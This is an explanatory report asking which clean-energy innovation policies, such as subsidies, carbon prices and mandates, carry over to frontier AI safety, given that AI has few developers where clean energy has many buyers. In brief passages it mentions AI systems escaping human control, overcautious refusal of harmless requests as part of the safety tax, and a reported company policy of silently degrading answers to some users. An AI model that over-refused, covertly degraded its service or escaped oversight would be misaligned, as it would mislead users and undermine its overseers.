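# Many buyers of clean technology, few developers of frontier AI: which innovation policies carry over

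## What innovation policy is, and why AI safety advocates look to clean energy

Innovation policy is government action that changes which technologies people develop and which ones they adopt. It includes research grants, tax credits, purchase subsidies, prizes, guaranteed prices and legal standards. Governments have tried nearly all of these on clean energy, meaning technologies that provide power, heat or transport while emitting little or no greenhouse gas. Over a few decades, solar power went from a costly niche product to one of the cheapest ways to make electricity.

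Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to promote safer AI methods much as they promoted low-carbon power. The economic argument carries over fairly well, but the mechanism may not. Clean energy spread through millions of purchases by households, firms and utilities, and policy mostly worked by making the clean option cheaper or better for each buyer. In contrast, a handful of companies decide how to build the most capable AI models. Some policy instruments work only when there are many buyers, and it isn't obvious in advance which ones.

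### Why markets supply too little of both

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal but not for the warming it causes or the lung disease downwind, so coal power sells for less than it costs society. In *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, a research review, Dugoua and Moscona (2025) argue that this missing price also shrinks the expected market for clean alternatives, so investors put less money into every stage of developing them, including laboratory research. For that reason they call unpriced pollution the "mother of all externalities".

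Research has a second problem, the knowledge spillover, in which one firm pays for a discovery and others use it. Many firms can use the same idea without using it up, and patents only partly keep rivals out because they disclose the invention, which lets competitors design around it. The firm bears all the cost and risk but captures only a fraction of the benefit, so it does less research than society would want. This affects all research, clean or dirty, but Dugoua and Moscona cite a study in which clean patents drew up to 60% more citations from later patents than dirty ones did, which suggests that more of their value goes to others.

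A carbon price addresses pollution and research funding addresses the spillover, but neither policy addresses both. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) concluded in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* that the two failures together justify a portfolio of policies. An essay in the environmental magazine Grist gives the rule as one policy instrument per failure, and cites studies in which carbon pricing plus research support was more cost-effective than either policy alone.

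Both failures have counterparts in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain, likens many AI harms to pollution. A company that delays a release for another month of testing bears the cost of the delay, but if the model later helps somebody shut down a hospital network, other people bear most of the loss. Liability law only partly corrects this, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and so ignores potential damage beyond that sum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem among the distortions in the AI industry, along with a race for market share and an undersupply of safety research, which has high upfront costs and considerable spillovers.

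The argument is weaker for ordinary product faults. Customers who get bad answers can leave, and Trout finds that market forces do a fair amount to correct these faults. The problem is catastrophic accidents that harm people who were never customers.

Unlike a solar manufacturer, which gains little when a rival copies its cell design, an AI developer may well gain when its safety methods spill over to a rival. This is because, as Trout notes, an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island (the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania) would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Each developer therefore has some reason to share its safety work, but also some reason to wait for another developer to do the work.

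Nobody has measured well how large the shortfall is. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Its case that there is a shortfall rests on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

### Push, pull, price and standard

Economists sort the remedies by where in the innovation process they act. Technology push is support for research and development, before there is a product to sell. For example, the US Department of Energy gives Small Business Innovation Research grants to small firms. Dugoua and Moscona report that these grants raised patenting and later revenue, especially among firms short of money, and that each patent by a funded firm led to about three more by other inventors. Such spillovers are a fair argument for public funding.

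Demand-pull policies enlarge or guarantee the market for a technology. From 2010 to 2015, solar generators in the United Kingdom received a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for the power they produced. The economist Srivastav writes that commercial utility-scale solar grew fast in those years and that growth fell sharply when the government weakened the policy in 2016. Developers who expect a cut tend to rush their projects to beat it, which would exaggerate the drop, but it is hard to dispute that weakening the policy slowed growth.

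A carbon price charges emitters for each ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or permits they must buy. Dugoua and Moscona reproduce 2025 estimates by the investment bank Lazard of what electricity costs over a plant's lifetime. Coal power costs between $71 and $173 per megawatt-hour, and a carbon price of $40 to $60 a ton raises that to between $108 and $249. Power from efficient gas plants rises from $48–109 to $63–132. Power from large solar farms costs $38–78 with or without the carbon price. The charge makes clean power more competitive without officials having to choose between solar and wind, and firms that expect it have a reason to develop technology that emits less.

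A standard is a legal requirement. Under a renewable portfolio standard, a power company must get a set share of its electricity from renewable sources, whatever the price. The categories overlap. Dugoua and Moscona classify both this standard and carbon pricing as demand pull, because both enlarge the market for clean power. They also found that about 80% of the environmental-policy articles in the American Economic Association's journals since 2011 focused on market-based instruments, although non-market regulation is the most common policy in practice.

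Which policy instrument helps depends on how mature the technology is. Dugoua and Moscona use a scale of readiness levels that NASA devised in the 1970s, running from an idea at level 1 to a commercial product at level 9, with further levels for wide adoption. They mark demand pull as "not applicable" at the bottom of the scale. Nuclear fusion is there, at levels 1 to 3, and a guaranteed price for fusion power would do little today because nobody has a plant to sell it from. Much AI safety research is arguably in the same position, especially methods for systems more capable than their overseers.

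### Frontier developers and the risks they run

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. The catastrophic risks raised most often are that models will help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that AI systems will act outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year, mostly as voluntary commitments.

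### Differential technology development

The idea of differential technology development connects these risks to clean energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments, funders and companies look at technologies as a portfolio and influence the order in which they arrive, delaying those that raise a given risk and advancing those that lower it. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, states the principle in a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." The paper's 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renamed the idea but kept the opening example of low-emission technology, presented as a precedent showing that deliberate timing can curb a bad outcome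 for society.

They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. In Sandberg's examples, carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies a fossil-fuel plant to do less harm. A vaccine is a defensive technology because it protects people from a pathogen without changing the pathogen. Clean energy is a substitute because it provides the same benefit as fossil fuels with less risk.

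Most AI safety work is more like carbon capture than solar power, which the analogy with clean energy tends to hide. Solar is the more optimistic precedent because it is a substitute for fossil fuels, and a substitute can become cheaper than what it replaces, at which point buyers switch for their own reasons. Carbon capture is added to a plant and never makes it cheaper to run. Safety researchers similarly try to change the behavior of a model that a company wants to build anyway. The comparison with carbon capture is probably too pessimistic, though, because safety methods sometimes improve the product, since a model that reliably does what its user wants is easier to sell.

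It can also be hard to know which technologies reduce risk. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance, but Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that well-informed people disagree about many other cases. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, but a country behind it might feel freer to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it might help with other dangers, and Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way now. Sandberg concedes part of this, and expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, which include AI, because their effects are hard to foresee. Sandbrink and colleagues find that anticipating effects and changing the timing are both "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one lens alongside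 broader governance.

The more groups that can release a technology, the more likely it is that at least one will do so when it shouldn't. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that releasing some technology would be a mistake, and that each of *n* well-meaning groups has an independent chance *p* of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, that is about 23% for five groups and over 99% for a hundred. Restraint is therefore easier with few actors. Having many actors helps beneficial projects, because one willing funder is enough to get a safety technology built, although that does not ensure that anyone will use it.

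### The safety tax

Whether a developer uses a safer method depends partly on what it gives up by doing so. EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines this tax, also called the safety tax, as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, which roughly means that the system tries to do what people want. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry includes lost performance as well as money in that cost, and describes a range from "no tax", where an aligned system loses nothing, to "max tax", where alignment makes the system useless.

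Researchers have turned this into something they can measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores on a set of general tests:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the test score. If a model scores 80 before and 77 after, the tax is 3 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning ability and counts the tax as zero whenever performance holds steady or improves. Such scores don't capture the whole tax. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out that ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so it measures how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model will refuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also considers engineering effort, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing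 training process and reduces capability only slightly.

The safety tax resembles the extra price of a clean product over a dirty one. If an electric car costs $5,000 more than a comparable petrol car, a government can pay the buyer the difference. The safety tax comes as lower test scores, refused requests and months of delay, so it is harder to know how large a subsidy should be. It also depends on what rivals do. A household that pays extra for a heat pump doesn't fall behind its neighbours, but a developer that ships a slower or later model may lose customers to one that didn't take the same precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* gives this as a reason why developers may find it hard to commit to strict safety standards alone.

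*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses two ways to deal with the safety tax. One is to reduce it, by designing algorithms that are easier to align or finding ways to align existing ones without losing performance. The other is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to do so or helping groups of them coordinate. Clean-energy policy did both, because paying extra for early solar panels gave manufacturers experience that lowered the price of later ones. Nobody has shown that paying the safety tax on one model lowers it for the next.

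### How alike the two risks are

Analysts who know climate policy see similarities between it and AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether AI safety is a good that benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing to it. If it is, governments face the same temptation to let others pay as they do with emissions cuts.

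A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, compared AI risk with climate risk more directly. Its author, an energy-policy researcher, argued that both risks are global, could be irreversible, and carry a small chance of catastrophe. The essay borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument about climate change that a plausible catastrophe can justify a strong response even if it is unlikely. The author admits not knowing how likely the AI scenarios are.

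The main difference the essay draws between climate change and AI is timing. The worst climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophe within several years. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy solar power, which needed decades of research and subsidy to become cheap. Politics may be slow as well, since the same author says that carbon prices and other well-studied energy policies remain unused at the federal level in the United States.

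The harm also builds up differently. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a policy that gets nine in ten households to switch to clean technology removes most of their emissions, and the remaining households can be left for later. If nine out of ten frontier developers adopt a safety method, the tenth could still pose most of the original danger. However, a government can meet with all ten developers at once, which was never possible with everyone who buys cars and boilers.

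## How millions of purchases spread clean technology

By July 2026, the United States had more than 6 million solar installations, 97% of them for homes, according to Pro Builder's *Solar Installations Grow Across the US* (2026). Australians put more solar capacity on their roofs in 2026 than in any earlier year, Vorrath reported that December in *Rooftop solar has officially had its biggest year ever* (2026). Britain also set an annual record for rooftop installations, with more than a month of the year left, according to Joule Post's *UK Rooftop Solar Passes 270,000 Installations in 2026, a New Annual Record* (2026). Electric cars have spread further. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) counted more than 20 million sales in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, although only about 5% of the cars on the road are electric. In *Close to 30% of cars sold this year are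 set to be electric* (2026), the agency forecast 23 million sales for 2026.

These buyers respond quickly to policy. In the first quarter of 2026, electric car sales were 8% lower than a year earlier, which Outlook Business (2026) attributes largely to policy changes in major economies, such as China's return to a 5% purchase tax. *Rooftop Solar Is Having a Rough One* (Gearino, 2026) reports that American solar panel sales also suffered after tax credits expired and new tariffs took effect. In both cases, government policy influenced a great many buyers by changing prices, without officials having to talk to them.

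### Which buyers a rebate moves

Households differ in how much they value solar panels. A family with a sunny roof and high electricity bills saves more than one with a shaded roof, and some people simply like producing clean power. Hughes and Podolefsky (2015), in *Getting Green with Solar Subsidies*, assume that a household buys when the savings it expects over the panels' life, plus the value it places on producing clean power, exceed the price after rebates. At any given price, some households, which economists call marginal adopters, fall just short of buying. A slightly larger rebate will lead them to buy.

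The economists Hughes and Podolefsky measured this effect in the California Solar Initiative, a rebate program that began in 2007. The rebate started at $2.50 per watt of capacity and fell in steps as each utility's customers installed more solar. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison reached the steps on different dates, so people on either side of the border between their territories often faced different rebates on the same day. The border dates from the early 1900s, when the area was largely rural, so it should have little to do with who wants solar panels now. Hughes and Podolefsky compared zip codes in a 20-mile-wide corridor along the border. They left out the four weeks before and after each rebate cut, because households rushed to apply before the rate dropped.

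Hughes and Podolefsky found that raising the rebate on a typical system from $5,600 to $6,070 would increase installations by about 10%. Across all three utilities in the program, they estimate that rebates caused roughly 53,000 of the 99,000 installations up to October 2012. The other 46,000 households would have bought solar anyway, and they collected about $121 million of the $440 million that the program paid out. Some of this waste is hard to avoid when nobody can tell which buyers need the rebate. Hughes and Podolefsky also cite a study of tax rebates for hybrid cars in which the waste was much worse, with about 74% of the buyers willing to buy a hybrid without the rebate.

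The exact share for California is uncertain. The estimated effect is much smaller if we assume both utilities followed the same trend from year to year. Another economist, Burr, calculated in 2012 that installations would have been 85% lower without the subsidies. Comparing the utilities' entire territories gave much the same answer as comparing areas near their border, so some unmeasured difference between the two companies' customers could still be affecting the result. But it would be strange if rebates had no effect, given how applications jumped before each cut.

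Buyers respond to the form of an incentive as well as its size. One of the car studies that Hughes and Podolefsky review found that waiving sales tax had ten times the effect of an income tax credit, partly because the waiver was immediate and simple.

### How early purchases bring later ones

By 2012 the California rebate had fallen to 20 or 25 cents a watt, yet the two largest utilities were each adding almost 50 home systems a day, up from nearly none in 2007. One reason is that the average price of a system had dropped from about $10 a watt to $6.

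Prices fall partly because manufacturers and installers get better with practice, which economists call learning by doing. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Low-Carbon Policies*, a World Bank study by Chewpreecha, de Nicola and colleagues (2026), the capital cost of solar power falls by 0.25% for every 1% increase in the total capacity ever installed worldwide. At that rate, each doubling of that capacity cuts the cost by about 16%. Between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of solar power fell by 90%.

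Learning by doing strengthens the case for a subsidy because today's buyers lower the price for later buyers but get nothing for it. *Learning by Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California* found that a subsidy about as large as California's would maximize net benefits to society, provided that purchases lower costs and individual firms can't keep the gains to themselves. Without those conditions, the case for such a large subsidy is much weaker.

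Early buyers may also persuade their neighbours. This is difficult to show because people who live near each other tend to be alike, and a street full of environmentalists will have many solar panels even if none of them influence each other. Bollinger and Gillingham (2012), in *Peer Effects in the Diffusion of Solar Photovoltaic Panels*, addressed this by using the delay between ordering a system and having it installed. They assumed that panels influence neighbours only once installed, and tested whether requests for new systems rose when earlier orders in the same zip code were completed. Their data covered 85,046 requested home installations in California, according to *Solar power is contagious* (2012), a summary from Yale University.

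In a zip code with the average number of owner-occupied homes, each additional installation raised the daily probability of another adoption by 0.78 percentage points. A follow-up article, *Do peer effects matter* (Bollinger and Gillingham, 2012), gives the effect on a single household as 1.567 in a million per day, which implies about 5,000 homes in the average zip code. Over a year, the same rate would mean nearly three extra installations for each one already there. No neighbourhood could sustain that for long, so the number is better read as a short-run effect in a young market than as a constant. Bollinger and Gillingham warn that it could change if market conditions do.

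A slightly stronger neighbour effect can lead many more households to adopt solar over time. In the follow-up, Bollinger and Gillingham simulated 1,000 zip codes of 1,000 households each, none of which had solar at the start. After twelve years, 4.16% of households had adopted it. With a neighbour effect 10% stronger, 5.79% had, or 39% more. This shows why early adopters matter more than their number suggests, though the simulation probably overstates the gain because it keeps the effect constant for all twelve years.

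Neighbours' influence on solar adoption seems to come partly from people seeing the panels. In *Visibility and Peer Influence in Durable Good Adoption*, Bollinger, Gillingham and Kirkpatrick found that systems visible from the road affected decisions on the same street out to at least 500 meters, while hidden ones did so only within 100 meters. According to slides from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, neighbour influence has mainly driven adoption among relatively affluent households.

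### A million households and five firms

A hypothetical example shows how much the spread of clean technology depends on the number of buyers. Suppose a clean heating system costs more than a gas boiler, and the smallest subsidy that would persuade each household to switch is spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. A $1,000 subsidy would then persuade 5% of households, those that would switch for less than $1,000.

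Among a million households, that is about 50,000 purchases. If households decide independently, the actual number will be within about 430 of that figure 95% of the time. The government can therefore estimate the total without knowing which households will switch.

These purchases then lead to more by lowering the price. Suppose every 50,000 purchases let manufacturers cut the price by $200, and that cut leads another 1% of households, or 10,000, to buy. Their purchases lower the price by another $40, which leads 2,000 more to buy, and so on until the total reaches 62,500. The total would be higher if buyers also talked to their neighbours about their new heating.

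Now suppose the buyers are five firms whose break-even points come from the same range. The $1,000 subsidy has a 5% chance of tipping each one. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that no firm switches, a 20% chance that exactly one does, and about a 2% chance that two or more do. On average 5% of firms switch, the same share as for households, but that average is of little use to an official who gets one try with five firms. Most of the time, there are no early purchases to lower the price or persuade anyone else.

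A larger subsidy would help. The government would have to offer about $2,600 for an even chance of tipping at least one firm, and about $17,400 for an even chance of tipping all five. If the danger comes from whichever firm holds out, the government would need to offer the larger amount. Subsidies to AI developers face this problem.

Real firms also watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If all five had the same break-even point, the $1,000 subsidy would have a 5% chance of getting all of them to switch, and otherwise none would. If a firm's main worry is that its rivals won't switch, its break-even point might fall sharply once they commit, but a subsidy would not address that worry.

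### Why prices can do little at first

Even with many buyers, a lower price may have little effect on a technology that hardly anyone uses yet. This is the main argument of the World Bank study by Chewpreecha and colleagues, who simulated electricity generation in Thailand, Indonesia, Viet Nam and China up to 2050 or later. In their model, investors face different costs and new technologies take time to spread.

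Most older models of energy policy have everyone switch to whichever technology is cheapest on average. In this one, costs vary from project to project, and the probability that solar power is cheaper than coal for a given project is:

F = 1 / (1 + exp((solar's average cost − coal's average cost) / σ))

Here σ measures how widely costs vary. If solar and coal cost the same on average, solar is cheaper for half of the projects. If solar is $10 per megawatt-hour cheaper on average and σ is also $10, solar is cheaper for 73% of them. A carbon tax that adds another $10 to the cost of coal power raises this to 88%. The tax changes the choice for projects where coal was only slightly cheaper, much as a rebate does for households that were close to buying.

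A second equation governs how fast market shares change. With only two technologies, it comes to:

change in solar's share = S × (1 − S) × (rate at which solar replaces coal − rate at which coal replaces solar)

S is solar's current share. The replacement rates depend on F, on how long a solar farm takes to build and on how long coal plants last. Because the formula multiplies everything by S, a technology with a tiny share grows slowly even when it is cheap. Chewpreecha and colleagues justify this by arguing that skilled workers, supply chains and investors' familiarity all favor the established technology. For the same cost advantage, solar at 25% of a two-technology market would gain share about seven times as fast as solar at 2.8%.

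Solar's share in Thailand was 2.8% in 2023. In a simulation, a carbon tax rising from $20 a ton in 2025 to $100 in 2050 lifted solar's share in 2050 from 6.4% to 15.7% and cut emissions from power generation by 22.4%. When the simulation started with a hypothetical solar share of 25% instead, the same tax cut emissions by 49.6%.

For Viet Nam, they calculated how strong each policy would have to be to avoid the same 292 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 2025 and 2050.

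| Policy | Strength needed in Viet Nam |
|---|---|
| Carbon tax | $10.50 a ton in 2025, rising to $100 by 2050 |
| Solar subsidy | 88% of capital costs |
| Solar mandate | A one-time 3.3% increase in solar's share of generation in 2025 |
| Early coal closure | Coal plants close after 33 years instead of 40 |

Solar subsidies around the world typically cover between 20% and 60% of costs, so 88% would be unusually high. The mandate seems modest by comparison. A subsidy or tax changes F, but its effect is limited while S is small, whereas a mandate raises S directly. In the simulation, the mandate cut emissions at once but its effect then weakened. The carbon tax started slowly and did more later, partly because the researchers chose a tax that starts low. They suggest using mandates or public purchases to get a new technology started, and carbon prices once it has begun to spread.

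However, the researchers built this advantage for established technologies into the model, so the results are not independent evidence that it exists. Viet Nam's history also suggests that a small share need not be a lasting obstacle, since solar grew from under 3% of its electricity in 2019 to 11% in 2022. The study doesn't estimate each policy's overall cost to society, so a mandate that looks smaller could still cost more.

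Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, disputes that clean technology needs a big initial push. He argues that learning by doing favors whichever technology already has the larger market, which for most of history meant fossil fuels. In his account, clean technologies catch up because their inventors borrow from other fields. Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries, and the inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs drew on earlier semiconductor research. Donald measures this borrowing using citations between US patents and finds that moderate, steady support for clean research is better than a burst of very large subsidies.

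The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Donald looks mostly at what researchers invent and the World Bank team mostly at what power companies build. A country could reasonably spend steadily on research and still order its utilities to install some solar. Steady support also works slowly. In Donald's model, with a $51 carbon price and a 30% research subsidy, transport takes 83 years to get halfway to its new long-run balance, and electricity takes 97.

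### Small units and large ones

Solar panels and nuclear plants both produce electricity, but solar can be bought one panel at a time. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) call technologies granular if they come in many small, cheap units, and lumpy if they come in a few large, costly ones. They place technologies on a continuum by the size of a unit in megawatts or its cost in dollars, with electric bicycles near the granular end and carbon capture plants near the lumpy end.

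They collected data on a wide range of energy technologies and plotted unit size or cost against nine factors that matter for a fast transition, six of which are listed below. R² is the share of the variation in each factor that unit size or cost accounts for.

| Measure | More granular technologies have | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 1% to 50% of the market | Shorter times | 0.22 |
| Cost reduction per doubling of total capacity | Larger reductions | 0.33 |
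| Technical lifetime | Shorter lifetimes | 0.80 |
| Number of component parts | Fewer parts | 0.77 |
| Jobs per unit of energy | More jobs | 0.78 |
| Potential for saving energy | Larger savings | 0.35 |

Repetition explains the faster learning. A factory that makes a million panels has a million chances to improve, while a company that builds one reactor a decade has very few. Large technologies can also get cheaper, but mainly by being built bigger. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which bigger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. For solar panels, bigger factories explain over a third of the fall between 2001 and 2012.

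Unit cost accounts for only 22% of the differences in speed of adoption, which is the weakest fit in the table and the one that matters most here. The comparison also doesn't control for how profitable each technology was. Cars were an exception to the pattern, since they are fairly granular but spread slowly while societies built roads and rearranged cities around them. A broader review (Wilson, Nemet and colleagues, 2025, in *ERL focus issue on technology and global change*) describes a study of historical data in which solar and wind spread faster and more widely than nuclear power. That fits the pattern, although nuclear power differs from solar in much more than size.

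Wilson and Grubler's team also warns that small units can't always replace large ones. They know of no small-unit substitute for long-distance flights or for making steel and cement. Many small units also have to work together, which requires common standards and sometimes a new grid.

Two of their exceptions are particularly relevant to safety technology. Nuclear power and flue gas desulphurization, which removes sulphur from power plant exhaust, both became more expensive as companies built more of them, but still spread with strong support from governments and other institutions. Desulphurization, like carbon capture, is a closer precedent for most AI safety work than solar panels are.

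### Few adopters and few suppliers

Households make only some of the decisions about clean energy. Utilities decide what many large power plants burn, and regulators or ministries often decide what utilities may do. In Indonesia, the state-owned utility PLN signs contracts with coal plants that often guarantee prices for up to ten years. Cheaper solar panels have limited appeal to a utility that has already promised to buy coal power. Solar supplied 0.09% of the country's electricity in 2023.

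Chewpreecha and colleagues modeled closing Indonesian coal plants ten years early, which approximates ending those guarantees. Emissions in 2050 were 9.5% lower, but gas replaced most of the lost coal power, and solar's share rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%. Having one big buyer doesn't explain all of this, because Indonesia also subsidizes coal. But the case suggests that prices have much less influence when a single organization has long contracts and political instructions to follow. A reluctant utility in Indonesia doesn't undo what buyers achieve elsewhere.

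Some household decisions are also less dispersed than they look. Joule Post reports that more than a third of the certified solar systems installed in Britain last year went onto newly built homes. Housebuilders choose the panels for those homes, and a new building standard is about to make panels a default feature. In California, outside companies rather than homeowners owned about 7% of the systems in the rebate program in 2007 and 53% in 2011. Those companies leased the panels to households or sold them the power, so a few firms handled the financing and equipment for thousands of roofs. Adoption stayed dispersed, because each homeowner still had to agree.

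Manufacturing is far more concentrated. Factories in China make most of the world's solar panels, and China had over 80% of the world's battery cell manufacturing capacity in 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *IEA Forecasts Global EV Sales to Rise 15% to 23 Million Units* (2026). Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide that year, as pv magazine Australia's *Nearly 30% of cars sold in 2026 to be electric* (2026) reports. Yet electric car sales reached record levels in nearly 100 countries.

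Concentrated supply didn't stop clean technology from spreading, because manufacturers want to sell as much of it as they can, and it may even have helped. In the World Bank's simulation of China meeting its climate targets, Chinese investment makes solar power in the rest of the world 3.7% cheaper by 2040 than it would otherwise be. Other countries also cut about one additional ton of emissions for every nine that China cuts, without any new policy of their own. The drawbacks are largely political. Tariffs can raise prices for everyone who depends on the same suppliers, and Belgian voters punished the governing parties for a generous solar subsidy once they realized that other taxpayers would pay for it and foreign manufacturers would benefit.

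How many companies make a technology matters less than how many people or companies decide whether to use it. A household can choose solar power over coal power even if every panel comes from the same factory, but the manufacturer decides how that factory gets its own electricity, however many customers it has. Safety methods for frontier AI are much like the factory's electricity, because the developer decides how to train a model, even if the model has a great many users.

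## Which AI decisions a few developers make, and which many organisations make

People who call AI concentrated can mean at least three things, which the EA Forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates. Development is concentrated when a few companies build most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when a few companies run those models for everyone else. Control over use is concentrated when a few people decide what tasks the models do.

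Any of these can change without the others. A developer could license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, which would spread out service provision but leave development as concentrated as before. The essay describes development as becoming concentrated and service provision as consolidating, while many users keep control over what they do with AI.

Service provision is probably the hardest of these to judge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's interface for programmers handled at the end of March 2026. The comparison favors Fireworks, because OpenAI's figure is months older and leaves out ChatGPT, but it shows that independent hosts can operate on a very large scale.

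The essay argues that one catastrophe scenario, in which all powerful AI systems act together as a single agent with a harmful goal, is less plausible if billions of users direct the systems to different ends, even if a few companies build them all. But users only choose what a model works on, while the developer's training shapes how every copy behaves. A fault from training would be present in all the copies, whatever their users asked for, so widespread control over everyday use is only a partial protection.

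### Who decides what

Frontier developers make five kinds of decisions that directly affect catastrophic risk: how to train a model, what safeguards to add, how to protect its weights, how to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners.

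| Decision | Who decides for a closed model | Who decides for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The developer, then anyone who trains the model further |
| Safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring | The developer, and companies that build products on the model | Whoever runs the model, who can also remove them |
| Security of the weights | The developer and its cloud providers | The developer, until it publishes them |
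| Use inside the company before release | The developer | The developer |
| Release | The developer, within the law | The developer, who can't undo it |
| Tasks, and access to data, money or machines | Each customer, within the developer's terms | Whoever runs the model |

For a closed model, only the decision about which tasks to give it and what to let it access resembles a household's decision to buy solar panels. A hospital decides for itself whether to let an AI system read patient records, and a bank decides whether to let one move money. Thousands of other organisations make similar decisions.

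Outsiders can sometimes change a developer's decisions. In 2026, Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is bothered less by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. The company also decides who may use its models for sensitive security work. In October 2026 it reorganized that access into three tiers, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

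Outsiders have the least influence over internal use. A company can use a new model in its own research well before it tells anyone that the model exists, so customers may not know there is anything to object to. Their purchases affect the decision only by paying for the research.

### The leading developers in late 2026

Laws on frontier AI define frontier developers in different ways, but the same few companies lead in both capability and computing power. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored a record 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, according to an earlier issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

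According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the five largest American frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of who uses this computing power, who owns it and where it is.

| What Epoch AI estimated | Share of the world's AI computing power |
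|---|---|
| Used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 10–15% |
| Used by the five developers, end of 2025 | Probably under 50% |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, end of 2025 | 71% |
| Delivered to the United States since 2022 | 72% |
| Delivered to China since 2022 | About 10% |

The figures on use come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which Epoch AI describes as more tentative than its standard data work. Epoch AI found that the share the five cloud companies own has risen from 63% in early 2024. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these companies for almost all their computing power. Governments therefore have a second small group to deal with, and a cloud company might be able to enforce a rule that a developer resisted. However, Google and Meta are in both groups, so this is less of a check on them.

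The developers' share is probably growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, so the newest half would outperform everything older.

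New competitors face high costs. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, an unusually large investment that can't be made in small steps. A financial crash wouldn't necessarily help these competitors. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened with railroads.

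### How far behind the others are

Developers that publish their weights are months behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

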